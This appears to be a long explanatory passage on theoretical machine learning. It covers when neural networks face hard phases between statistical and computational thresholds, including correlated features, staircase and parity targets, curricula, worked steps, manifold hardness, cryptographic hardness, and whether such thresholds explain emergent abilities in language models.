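The help disappears when the informative direction is weak. In the synthetic task, a variance of 0.1 at the informative frequency makes the initial signal about 100 times weaker than with equal variances, and the strong frequencies only distract the neuron. A medical scan in which a faint mark separates the healthy from the sick might be like this. (At the other extreme, if the informative direction is the strongest of all, principal component analysis can find it without a neural network.)

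### Correlated features

A direction that is easy to learn can also help a network find a harder one if the features along the two directions occur together. Bardone and Goldt showed this in a task where the learner must distinguish Gaussian noise from inputs with two hidden directions, u and v. The inputs vary more than noise does along u, which affects their pairwise correlations. Each input is also shifted along v with a random sign, but a rescaling removes the effect of this shift on the pairwise correlations, so v can be detected only from higher-order statistics.

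A single neuron trained in one pass needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs contain only u, and about d³ if they contain only v. Putting both directions in the same data doesn't help by itself. Bardone and Goldt proved that v still takes about d³ examples at small learning rates if the strength of the feature along u is independent of the sign of the shift along v.

If the shift along v is correlated with the feature along u, for example because they always have the same sign, then about d examples (again up to logarithmic factors) are enough to start learning both directions. At d = 1,000, this reduces the number of examples needed to start learning v from about a billion to thousands, or tens of thousands with the logarithmic factors.

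The correlation helps because it makes the loss pull the neuron towards v more strongly near the random start. Without it, the pull is proportional to the cube of the neuron's overlap with v, and at d = 1,000 that cube is about 0.00003. The correlation adds a pull towards v proportional to the neuron's overlap with u, which is about 0.03 at the start, a thousand times larger, and grows as the neuron learns u. In the toy models' terms, the correlation lowers the information exponent along v from 4 to 2.

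The correlation between the features also makes the pairwise correlations of the inputs depend on v, so Bardone and Goldt checked whether the network learns higher-order statistics as well. They found that it does, and much sooner than when the features are independent. They tested a network with 512 hidden neurons and 128 inputs on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and pairwise correlations as the real task. Its loss on these inputs diverged from its loss on the real ones after about 10,000 steps, compared with a million or more when the features were independent.

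The speed-up requires the features themselves to be correlated, and it isn't enough for the directions u and v to point partly the same way. A single neuron also needs the right signs at the start. If it overlaps positively with u and negatively with v, as happens in about half of all runs, the correlation pushes both overlaps towards zero. The wide networks in the simulations didn't have this problem, presumably because some of their neurons started with the right signs. The theory covers only the search at the start of training, before the neuron finds the directions.

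Bardone and Goldt argue that correlated features explain why networks learn CIFAR-10 without plateaus, because the loss curve in the correlated version of their task looks similar. This is weak evidence, since other kinds of structure can also produce a smooth curve. The power-law spectra that Ricci and colleagues studied could also explain the lack of plateaus, and photographs may well have both properties.

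When features are correlated, the data contain a simple signal that any efficient algorithm could use, and gradient descent does use it. Correlation therefore lowers the computational threshold as well as the network threshold.

### Staircase targets

The target can also help the learner find the relevant inputs. Suppose each of 1,000 inputs is +1 or −1 at random. The targets x₁x₂x₃ (a three-bit parity) and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ depend on the same three inputs, and the learner doesn't know which three.

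When the target is x₁x₂x₃, the gradient on a neuron's weight for x₁ is proportional to the product of its weights for x₂ and x₃. Each of these starts at about 0.03, so the gradient is only about 0.001, and the same is true for the other two weights.

When the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the term x₁ gives the first weight a full-strength gradient from the start of training. As that weight grows, x₁x₂ gives the second weight a gradient proportional to the first weight. Then x₁x₂x₃ gives the third weight a gradient proportional to the product of the first two. Theorists call such targets staircases because the network learns one term after another.

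Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that a wide two-layer network trained in one pass can learn the sum, but not the product, from a number of examples proportional to d. Any method that fits a linear model to fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples (a billion here) for either target, because it cannot build on what it has already learned.

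*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) generalises this. A target's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds when the terms are listed in the order that keeps this number smallest. The paper conjectures that, ignoring logarithms, one-pass training on the squared loss needs about d examples when the leap is 1 or 2, and about d^(leap − 1) when it is larger. For ±1 inputs and d = 1,000, training would need about a thousand examples at leap 1 or 2, a million at leap 3 and a billion at leap 4.

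| Target | Leap | Examples for one-pass training |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 1,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁵ |

With 1,000 inputs, adding the intermediate term x₁x₂x₃ to a six-bit parity reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of a billion. In a simulation with d = 100 inputs, a network of 300 neurons learned a target containing a product of 14 inputs and products of one, five and nine of those same inputs. The loss fell in four steps, the last after about d⁴, or 100 million, examples. By the same formula, the 14-bit parity alone would take about 10²⁶ examples.

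The conjecture is unproved in general, but the 2023 paper proves it for certain targets with Gaussian inputs, using a procedure that trains the layers one after the other and limits the size of the weights. The paper also proves that algorithms that use only correlations with the label need more computation as the leap grows, which supports the conjecture.

Symmetry can prevent a network from learning a staircase target such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this target unchanged, so the network treats the members of each pair alike and can't learn that x₃ belongs with x₁ rather than x₂. Almost any change to the coefficients breaks the symmetry and makes the target learnable. Such exact symmetries are probably rare in real tasks.

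A more worrying failure occurs when many inputs matter. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of 50 inputs plus a parity on an unknown half of them. The leap is 1, because the sum reveals all 50 relevant inputs. The network still has to learn which 25 the parity uses, out of about 10¹⁴ possibilities. So a staircase can reveal which inputs matter without making the parity easy to learn.

Since 2023, researchers have found that the leap overstates the difficulty of many targets with real-valued labels. Training that reuses batches transforms the labels, as it does for single neurons, so Defilippis and colleagues describe the information exponent, a close relative of the leap, as too restrictive. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) refers to a replacement, the generative leap exponent, which accounts for label transformations. For example,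 if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are Gaussian, their product has leap 3. Its square tends to be large when any of the inputs is far from zero, so squaring the label lowers the leap to 2. Label transformations can't help with parities of ±1 inputs, so staircases matter most for parity-like targets.

### Easy examples and curricula

Parity on balanced random bits is the hardest case for gradient descent, but it becomes much easier when some of the examples are drawn with unbalanced bits. In a five-bit parity on 100 bits, each bit is +1 or −1 and the label is the product of the five relevant bits. In a sparse example, each bit is −1 with a probability of only 1 per cent. About 37 per cent of sparse examples contain exactly one −1, and their label is −1 if that bit is relevant and +1 otherwise. Each of these examples shows whether one bit is relevant, so the learner no longer has to guess all five at once.

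*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies datasets in which a small fraction of the inputs are sparse and the rest are balanced. In standard training, each batch mixes both, and the balanced inputs mask the signal from the sparse ones. A curriculum trains on the sparse inputs first and then on the full dataset.

On d-bit inputs, a two-layer network trained with a curriculum that starts with sparse inputs provably learns any parity of a fixed number of bits in about d steps. If fewer than one input in d⁴ is sparse, noisy gradient descent without the curriculum needs at least about d² steps on any fully connected network of similar size. The theorem requires at least six relevant bits. At d = 1,000, the sparsity condition means that fewer than one input in a trillion is sparse, so a training set would have to be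 impractically large to contain enough sparse inputs for the curriculum. The proof also assumes layer-by-layer training, so it mainly shows that the order of the examples can matter at all.

In experiments with more realistic numbers, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on the five-bit parity with 100 inputs, using between 10,000 and a million examples. When sparse inputs were very rare, standard training needed about a million examples, which is also enough when all the inputs are balanced. The curriculum helped most when 1 per cent of the inputs were sparse. Standard training needed more data for longer parities, while 100,000 examples were enough for every parity length tested with the curriculum.

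The order of the examples matters less when many of them are easy. Standard training also needed fewer examples as the share of sparse inputs rose. When half the inputs were sparse, the curriculum increased the number of training steps. The curriculum gave no advantage when the "sparse" inputs were almost balanced. For targets with several terms, it mostly helped with the term of lowest degree. For example, it made the five-input product in x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆x₇x₈x₉x₁₀x₁₁ easier to learn, but not the six-input one. It hardly helped with ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆), where the first term is already easy.

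Selecting the easy examples took little computation in this case, because the learner only has to count the −1 entries in each input and doesn't need to know the target. Counting works because multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so an input with few −1 entries is a short version of the problem. Short examples may play a similar role in arithmetic or text, but they may not isolate one part of the problem at a time as neatly as they do for parities.

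Cornacchia and colleagues' result on randomly shifted inputs suggests that off-centre real inputs may already provide some of the help that the sparse examples give. The amount of help depends on how far off-centre the inputs are. If each bit has an average of 0.1 instead of 0, the covariance between a five-bit parity and one of its bits is only about 0.0001, and detecting it takes on the order of 100 million examples.

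### Worked steps in the training data

Training data can also include intermediate results. For a six-bit parity, the data can list the running product after each bit, rather than only the final answer. Chain-of-thought training, in which a language model learns to write out its reasoning before the answer, supplies such steps.

With 1,000 inputs, a learner that sees only the answer has about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of six positions to consider. If it also sees the running products, it can find the positions one at a time. The first running product equals one of the inputs, so there are 1,000 candidates. After 20 noise-free examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is about 0.1 per cent. Dividing the second running product by the first gives the next input, which again has at most 1,000 candidates. The learner can therefore do six searches of at most 1,000 candidates each,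 using the same 20 examples for all six.

Gradient descent should benefit similarly. If the network receives the previous running product as an input, each step is a product of two inputs, which has leap 2. By the leap formula, one-pass training needs about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 10¹⁵ for the six-bit parity without the intermediate steps.

In 2024, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update if the training loss includes the intermediate parities and the model is given the correct earlier steps at each point. Without intermediate supervision, gradient methods of limited precision need a very large number of steps. Kim and Suzuki also proved that a model that has to generate the whole chain of steps itself can learn efficiently if it gets additional data for checking them.

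The reduction in training examples depends on the size of the steps. If the worked solution lists only the product of the first three bits and then the final answer, each step combines three unknown bits, and one-pass training again needs about a million examples or more. Splitting the solution into smaller steps also gives the model more chances to make an error when it is used. A model that gets each of six steps right 99 per cent of the time gets the whole chain right about 94 per cent of the time.

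Power-law spectra and correlated features are present in the data whether or not anyone understands the task, but worked steps have to be written by someone who does. For a parity with unknown positions, the writer must already know which bits matter. Worked steps are available for textbook arithmetic because people know the procedure and have written out many examples. For a pattern nobody has found yet, such as an unknown rule linking a protein's sequence to its function, there are no worked solutions to learn from.

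## Is there evidence that real datasets or tasks contain hard phases?

Encrypted data almost certainly contain a hard phase, because people designed them that way. Nobody has demonstrated one in ordinary images, text or scientific measurements. The evidence there is indirect, and includes proofs that realistic-looking inputs can still be hard to learn from and experiments with real images.

### Why a hard phase is difficult to recognise

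In a toy problem the theorist picks the target and can calculate the statistical threshold, but nobody knows that threshold for a real dataset. So if a network fails to learn a task from 50,000 examples, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the examples don't determine the answer, the training method is poor, or the task is in a hard phase.

Showing that a real task has a hard phase requires evidence that the data determine an answer no efficient method finds. One network's failure is not enough, because another efficient method often succeeds on the same examples. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example, kept rising for years on the same 50,000 training images, so some of the older networks' errors were due to the networks rather than the data. It is also difficult to show that the data determine an answer, because the usual way is to find the answer, and finding it efficiently shows that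 the task is easy.

There are a few ways around this. Exhaustive search can find the answer on a small enough version of the problem, and an experimenter who generates the labels knows the answer in advance. Researchers could also train a network on a very large dataset, then continue training it on a small part of that dataset to see whether it keeps the good solution. This test is weaker than the hint test in the toy models because many other solutions may fit the small dataset equally well, in which case the data don't determine the good one.

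Hard phases probably also go unnoticed because of how researchers choose tasks. Most benchmarks test things people can do, such as recognising objects, so some efficient procedure exists, at least for a learner with a lifetime of experience. A task in a hard phase would look like it had no signal, and researchers tend to abandon such tasks.

The theory offers little help with this question. Maleki and colleagues point out that most work on gaps assumes independent, uniform observations and simple models, and they list the way gaps show up in deep learning as an open question.

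### Low-dimensional data can still be hard to learn from

The manifold hypothesis is one reason to expect real data to be easy. An image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, but realistic digits fill only a thin, curved surface in that space, because they differ mainly in things like slant and thickness. A smooth surface like this is a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions along it. If the difficulty of learning depended only on the intrinsic dimension, the powers of d in the toy models would matter much less.

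Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, proved that a low intrinsic dimension isn't enough to make neural networks efficiently learnable, even if the data manifold bends only gently. They measured bending by the manifold's reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply or if separate parts of it come close together.

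One hard example is a curve, which has intrinsic dimension 1. It winds through an n-dimensional unit cube and visits the corners in the order of a Gray code, which lists all n-bit strings so that each differs from the next in a single bit. A random point on the curve therefore looks much like a random string of bits. If the label is the parity of a hidden subset of those bits, learning it is about as hard as learning a parity on random bits, although a network with one hidden layer can represent the function.

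A curve with a reach of 0.5 in 50 dimensions can pass through 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. A gentler curve requires several coordinates for each bit. With a reach of 2 it requires 16, so a curve in 1,600 dimensions can still cover all 100-bit strings.

Kiani and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms need a number of queries exponential in a power of n whenever the reach grows more slowly than n^α for some α < 1/2. A second version of the theorem covers every polynomial-time algorithm, under a cryptographic assumption. One-dimensional data can therefore have a very wide hard phase, since it takes only about as many examples as there are bits to determine a parity.

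Learning becomes feasible if the manifold's volume (for a curve, its length) is also limited. The learner can then collect enough examples that almost every new input has a close neighbour among them, and copy that neighbour's label. This works because the output of a network with bounded weights can't change much over a short distance. The hard curve in 50 dimensions is roughly 10¹⁵ times as long as the cube's side, which is too long for this method. If the reach grows faster than √n, the length of the cube's diagonal, the manifold can't fold back on itself enough to have a large volume, so learning is always feasible in this sense.

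"Feasible" here means that the number of examples needed grows as a power of n when the intrinsic dimension is fixed. That number still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes about 1,000 times as many examples at an intrinsic dimension of 10, and about 10³⁰ times as many at 100.

Kiani and colleagues tested both cases. In the easy case, the inputs lay on a sphere inside a 10-dimensional subspace, and the targets came from a class that is provably hard for gradient-like methods to learn on Gaussian inputs. A network with 100 hidden neurons reached low test error from 1,000 examples, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. In the hard case, the inputs lay on the winding curve and the targets were parities. Networks with 2n hidden neurons learned these only when n was small, even with fresh examples at every step.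 Neither using three hidden layers nor varying the learning rate helped.

To see where real images fall, researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of three standard image sets with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. When a little noise is added to an image, the model's corrections point back towards the image manifold, and the number of independent corrections equals the number of directions leading off it.

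| Images of 784 pixels | Lowest estimate for a class | Highest estimate for a class |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 66 | 120 |
| Cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 128 | 205 |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 125 | 596 |

These dimensions are far too high for the argument about close neighbours to apply. Even for the simplest digit, halving the distance between examples would take about 10²⁰ times as many examples, but MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit. Networks classify these digits almost perfectly, so they must exploit something else, such as labels that stay the same over large regions. The theory separates the easy case from the hard one by volume, which the experiment did not measure. Kiani and colleagues place real images in an intermediate regime that neither of their theorems covers.

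The hard example needs awkward labels as well as a winding curve. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) shows that neither well-behaved inputs nor well-behaved targets alone guarantee that gradient methods work. If the label is a rapidly oscillating function of a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient contains almost no information about the weights, even for Gaussian inputs, and the loss surface is nearly flat except very close to the solution. Conversely, for almost any small target network, including one with random weights, gradient descent on whitened data (transformed so that its features are uncorrelated and have equal variance) fails for some input distributions. This second result assumes that certain lattice problems are hard.

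Whether a hard phase exists depends on the inputs and the labels together. The same photographs could be easy to sort by the object they show but practically impossible to sort by whether an odd or even number of 50 secretly chosen pixels are white, after rounding each pixel to black or white.

### Real images with artificial labels

Barbier and colleagues also used shrunken MNIST images as inputs in their experiments on wide networks, and their formula, extended to correlated inputs, still predicted the lowest achievable error fairly well. The labels came from a random target network, so the correct answer was known even though the images were real.

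This tests the optimal error, not hardness. It suggests that the calculation of what the data determine doesn't depend on perfectly isotropic inputs, which had been a reasonable concern about the whole theory. In their Gaussian experiments, Barbier and colleagues measured the best achievable error by starting the sampler close to the target's weights, so a good result doesn't show whether training could find those weights from a random start.

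The same design could test hardness, however. An experimenter could train networks on natural images at a range of dataset sizes, starting from either random weights or the target's weights, and compare the final errors. A persistent difference would be evidence of a hard phase with realistic inputs. The labels would still be artificial, because they would come from a random network, which gives similar importance to many unrelated features. The features that identify a digit, by contrast, probably differ a lot in strength and occur together, and both properties make learning easier.

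### Edges in natural images

The most direct evidence from real images concerns statistics beyond pairwise correlations. It starts from the gap between d and d² examples that Székely and colleagues found for a hidden non-Gaussian direction. The d² figure relies on the low-degree conjecture, which holds that if simple polynomials of the data fail, every polynomial-time algorithm fails too.

This task is hard because its data are whitened. Without whitening, the hidden direction would also change the variance of the inputs, and an efficient method could detect it from a number of examples proportional to d. With whitening, the first useful signal is in the fourth-order statistics. With on the order of d² examples, two-layer networks match the best efficient methods, but models with fixed random features in the first layer failed because they can fit only a quadratic function with that much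 data.

Székely and colleagues also tried artificial "images" with sharp edges, made by passing smooth random patterns through a function that flattens large values. The networks had to tell these from Gaussian patterns with the same pairwise correlations. As the dataset grew, the networks' accuracy appeared to jump from chance to well above it. A network whose first layer barely moved during training didn't learn from 20,000 examples, although each image had only 20 pixels. The jump shows how much data these networks needed, but nobody has worked out the statistical and computational thresholds that would show whether the task has a hard phase.

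*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) studied independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for the direction along which whitened inputs are least Gaussian. On small patches of natural photographs, ICA finds filters that respond to edges at a particular position and angle, and the first layers of image classifiers learn very similar filters. In three convolutional networks, the first layer's outputs became sharply less Gaussian between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, the one network whose filters were tracked, edge filters formed at the same time. ICA is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the first thing an image network learns.

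The table gives the number of examples each method needs to find one hidden direction in synthetic data, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A 16 × 16 pixel greyscale patch has d = 256.

| Method | Growth | At d = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, in principle | d | 256 |
| Best efficient methods | d² | 66,000 |
| One-pass gradient descent | d³ | 17 million |
| FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm | d⁴ | 4.3 billion |

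Gradient descent can reach a sample complexity of d² by averaging the loss over weights far from its current ones, but only if the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data. A classical measure based on the fourth power suits the data, unlike the two standard ones.

Ricci and colleagues then ran FastICA on patches from ImageNet. With 2d patches, the loss stayed near its starting value. With 2d² patches, or about 131,000 at d = 256, the algorithm found a non-Gaussian direction from the start. The theory for synthetic data predicts that it should fail with that many patches.

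Third-order statistics can't explain this result, because FastICA's measures treat positive and negative values alike and so can't detect them. Using a distribution with more extreme values didn't change the growth rate on synthetic data, but it produced larger random fluctuations, which may help. The most likely explanation is that photographs are very strongly non-Gaussian. The fourth moment of real patches was more than twice as large along an edge filter as along a random direction, compared with a ratio of two in the synthetic data with extreme values. The estimate for real patches converged slowly, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

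The failure at 2d patches is what we would expect from a hard phase between d and d², but it is weak evidence for one. FastICA is inefficient, so better algorithms might succeed where it fails. Nobody knows how many patches are needed in principle to determine the edge directions. The whitening step also removes uneven variances, which help networks learn from photographs, and correlations between simple and complex features, which Bardone and Goldt found can also help. Image classifiers normally train on images that still have both.

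A hard phase of this size would also have little practical effect on the first layer. AlexNet's first filters cover patches of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so d is 363 and d² is about 132,000. A few hundred photographs contain more patches than that, although neighbouring patches overlap and aren't independent. Because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, its first layer has a small d and many examples. The argument is weaker for features that span a whole image, which have a larger d and fewer examples.

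### Tasks designed to be hard

Encryption is the clearest case of a hard phase in real data. Suppose a learner sees messages paired with their encryptions under one secret 128-bit key and has to decrypt new messages. With a modern cipher that uses 128-bit blocks, two known blocks almost always determine the key. Searching for it means trying up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) keys, and no known attack on a good cipher is practical, however many examples the attacker can realistically collect.

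Extra data can replace computation in breaking some older ciphers. In 1994 Mitsuru Matsui broke DES, then the US encryption standard, using about nine trillion message blocks and their encrypted versions. One or two such pairs are enough in principle to determine the 56-bit key, but searching for it was out of reach for most attackers at the time. Matsui's attack instead used correlations between the parities of certain message, cipher and key bits, which were so faint that he needed trillions of pairs to distinguish them from chance.

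Noisy parities are a simpler example, and researchers also build encryption on them. Networks do about as badly on parities as the theory predicts. In a study of curricula, Abbe and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of five bits out of 100 balanced input bits. Standard training needed about a million examples, although about 27 are enough to determine which five bits matter. In Kiani and colleagues' experiments, adding neurons and layers did not enable networks to learn parities on longer inputs.

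These tasks show that real data can contain hard phases, but hardly anyone expects a network to learn them. Web pages used to train language models contain encrypted strings, for example, and in practice a model can do no better than treat them as random characters. The more important question is whether natural data resemble these tasks.

### The argument from hierarchy

One argument that natural data are learnable is that nature builds complicated things from simple parts in stages. Objects consist of parts, which consist of edges, and species descend from common ancestors by small changes. A deep network might recover such a hierarchy layer by layer.

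*Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016) proves a formal version of this using a model of evolution. Each species has a string of letters, such as DNA, and b descendants. Each descendant copies each letter with probability λ and otherwise replaces it with a random one. The learner sees only the species at the end of the tree, some with labels such as "dog" or "mammal", and must label the rest.

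An efficient algorithm can do this from the bottom up. It compares the strings to find close relatives, estimates their common ancestor's string, and then repeats the process on the ancestors. Mossel proved that it works if bλ² is above 1 and the strings are long enough. With two descendants per species, the first condition means that at least 71 per cent of the letters are copied correctly. If the alphabet is large, the algorithm also works between about 50 and 71 per cent. At those noise levels, methods that reduce the labelled examples to counts of a few letters at a time do barely better than guessing.

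The result shows that a hierarchy can make an otherwise difficult problem easy, depending on the noise at each stage. Mossel says these models are not appropriate for images or language. The algorithm also assumes the data come exactly from the model, and Mossel leaves open whether standard network training would succeed on such data.

Tomaso Poggio and co-authors make a more general argument in *Position* (2025), a paper on what a theory of deep learning must include. They prove a conjecture by Poggio and Maia Fraser that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. This means the function is a combination of simple functions that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of simple functions grows no faster than a power of the input dimension. The proof uses the fact that a computer can evaluate an efficiently computable function with a circuit of reasonable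 size, in which each gate has only a few inputs. Deep networks can imitate this circuit, so they can represent the function without exponentially many neurons.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory (2024)* disputes that the property is universal. Its counterexample is the path of a mass pulled by several others, which isn't a combination of a few functions that each depend on a small subset of the inputs. The disagreement is mostly about the word "few", because the definition in *Position* allows a large number of simple functions. The path meets that definition for a fixed duration and precision, since a computer can simulate it in many small steps that each add up forces between pairs of masses.

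The more serious limitation is that the theorem is about representing a function, while hard phases are about finding it. A six-bit parity is compositionally sparse because it takes only five steps that each combine two bits. Decrypting a message with a fixed key is also efficiently computable, so the theorem covers it too. If compositional sparsity made functions efficiently learnable from examples, an attacker could learn to decrypt any cipher with a fixed key from examples of encrypted and decrypted messages.

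### The argument from cryptography

Cryptography supports the opposite argument, that very simple processes can generate data that are hard to invert. Kiani and colleagues use an extreme example, a construction by Oded Goldreich, for the cryptographic version of their theorem. It starts with a string of random secret bits and computes each output bit by applying one fixed rule to a few of them, and which ones it uses is public. Cryptographers believe that, for suitable rules, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a long list of these outputs from random bits, even though the list contains far more bits than the secret. The process has a single layer and each step involves only a few variables, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth or complexity.

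The two arguments are compatible because they describe systems that differ in whether a learner can detect the intermediate stages from the data. In Mossel's trees, close relatives resemble each other, so the learner can recover the lowest level first and work upwards. In a parity, getting three of the six bits right gives no better predictions than getting none. Photographs seem closer to the trees, since edges can be detected without knowing what the object is, and networks learn simple statistics before complex ones.

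Cryptographers also have to work to remove such traces. They have broken many proposed ciphers, as Matsui did, by finding a small correlation that the designers missed. Natural processes are not designed to hide their intermediate stages, so it would be surprising if many natural tasks were as hard as decryption.

Natural data could still have a partly hidden structure, in which some of the signal is easy to find and the rest looks like noise. The wide networks that learned only the quadratic part of their target were in this position. On a real dataset, a researcher would see a model that performs fairly well but whose error stops falling, and would probably attribute the remaining error to label noise. Researchers can sometimes measure that noise by collecting several independent labels for the same input. Where they can't, a hard phase in part of the task would be very difficult to notice.

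## Do sharp thresholds explain abrupt jumps in what models can do?

Some abrupt jumps in language models probably come from a search problem like those in the toy models, where a network gets almost no feedback until it has nearly found a hidden pattern. The best evidence comes from small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which suddenly learn which earlier parts of a text to use. But the threshold in those experiments comes from the transformer rather than the task, since other learners solve the same kind of task with much less effort. Many other reported jumps have little to do with search. Some come from a harsh scoring rule, and others from the smaller model having too few layers for the task.

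### Jumps over data, training time and model size

A skill can appear abruptly as the dataset grows, as training goes on, or as the model gets larger.

| Jump over | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the network and its training method | one neuron learning phase retrieval at a sample ratio of about 6 |
| Training time | the network and its source of data | a network learning a sparse parity after a long plateau |
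| Model size | usually the dataset | larger language models starting to do arithmetic |

A hard phase is a range of data sizes, so the theory applies directly only to jumps that occur as the dataset grows. Most reported jumps in language models occur as model size increases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which made these jumps famous, does not plot abilities against dataset size, because many developers train every model in a family on the same number of examples.

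Jumps over training time are closer to the theory than jumps over model size. If every update uses fresh examples, the number of examples grows with the number of updates, so a jump over training time is also a jump over the amount of data. This is roughly how large language models are trained. Linking a data threshold to model size also requires showing that larger networks need less data.

### Sudden learning on sparse parities

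Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on sparse parities, including small fully connected networks, single neurons with unusual activations, and transformers. The networks learned small instances even though nothing in the training favoured solutions that use only a few bits. Their loss typically stayed flat for a long time before dropping abruptly.

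With n input bits, k of them relevant, the drop came after about n^O(k) updates, a power of n whose exponent grows in proportion to k. This nearly matches the lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, so ordinary training did about as well as theory allows for methods that rely on averages. Gaussian elimination, which doesn't rely on averages, would need far fewer examples when the labels are noise-free.

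Barak, Edelman and colleagues showed that gradient descent makes steady progress while the loss curve is flat, before the sudden drop. Blind guessing that eventually succeeds could produce a similar curve, and it would also take about n^O(k) updates. But if each neuron were guessing independently, much wider networks should have learned faster, and they did not.

The progress comes from a small difference between the gradients on relevant and irrelevant weights. Suppose each of 51 bits is +1 or −1 and the label is the product, or parity, of six of them. The gradient on a bit's weight depends on how the neuron's activity correlates with the label multiplied by that bit. This product is a parity of five bits if the bit is relevant, because the bit cancels out of the label, and a parity of seven bits if it is irrelevant.

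The activity of a ReLU neuron whose weights all start at +1 or −1 correlates more strongly with short parities than with long ones. The correlation is about 0.00015 for a five-bit parity and about 0.000016 for a seven-bit one, so training pushes a relevant weight about nine times as strongly for the five-bit parity. Detecting a correlation of 0.00015 takes about 50 million examples, less than three times the roughly 18 million that an averaging method needs at this size.

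The loss doesn't reflect this progress because the network's accuracy depends roughly on the product of the six relevant weights. The product is negligible at first, and doubling all six weights multiplies it by 64, so steady growth in the weights produces a late and steep rise in accuracy. Barak, Edelman and colleagues found that a simple measure, the largest distance any single weight has moved from its starting value, reveals the progress by rising while the loss is still flat.

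Accuracy does jump, but nothing abrupt happens inside the network. Some of the networks in the study had no plateau.

### How a data threshold can become a size threshold

Extra width didn't speed up learning when fresh examples kept arriving, but it does help when the dataset is fixed. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) recasts the statistical query bound for parities as a trade-off between dataset size, number of updates, number of neurons and luck, where more of one makes up for less of another. Width acts as a parallel search, because each additional neuron is another chance of a favourable start. The benefit was significant with sparse initialisation, in which each neuron starts out connected to only a few inputs.

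Suppose three of 50 bits are relevant and each neuron starts out connected to ten random bits. Each neuron has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being connected to all three relevant bits. For a neuron that is, there are only 120 possible sets of three bits instead of 19,600, so it needs far fewer examples to learn the parity.

| Number of neurons | Chance that at least one has all three relevant bits |
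|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 30 | 17% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 300 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

If the dataset is large enough for such a neuron but too small for the others, the network learns the parity only if it has at least one such neuron. The chance of success then rises gradually with width, but each network either succeeds or fails. Someone who trains one network at each width would therefore see a sudden jump, at a width that depends partly on luck. The jump would come from a statistical-computational gap, because a few dozen examples are enough to determine the three bits.

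This shows that a gap can produce a jump in ability as model size increases. Whether this happens in language models depends on whether the reported jumps are real and on what the models fail to find.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much training computation.

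The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how hard it is to diagnose a model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM then did well above chance with 540 billion parameters, without the significant changes to the architecture that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

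Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. If a test gives credit only when every token of the answer is right, a smooth improvement per token can look like a sudden jump.

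The table applies their formula to a five-digit answer, assuming one token per digit and independent errors. Each row shows a larger model with half the loss of the previous one.

| Loss per digit | Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | 0.06% | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 47% | 2.4% | 2.6 |
| 0.375 | 69% | 15% | 1.6 |
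| 0.19 | 83% | 39% | 0.9 |
| 0.09 | 91% | 63% | 0.4 |

The smallest model would usually score zero on a test of 200 questions, although it gets more than a fifth of the digits right. The number of wrong digits falls steadily over the same range.

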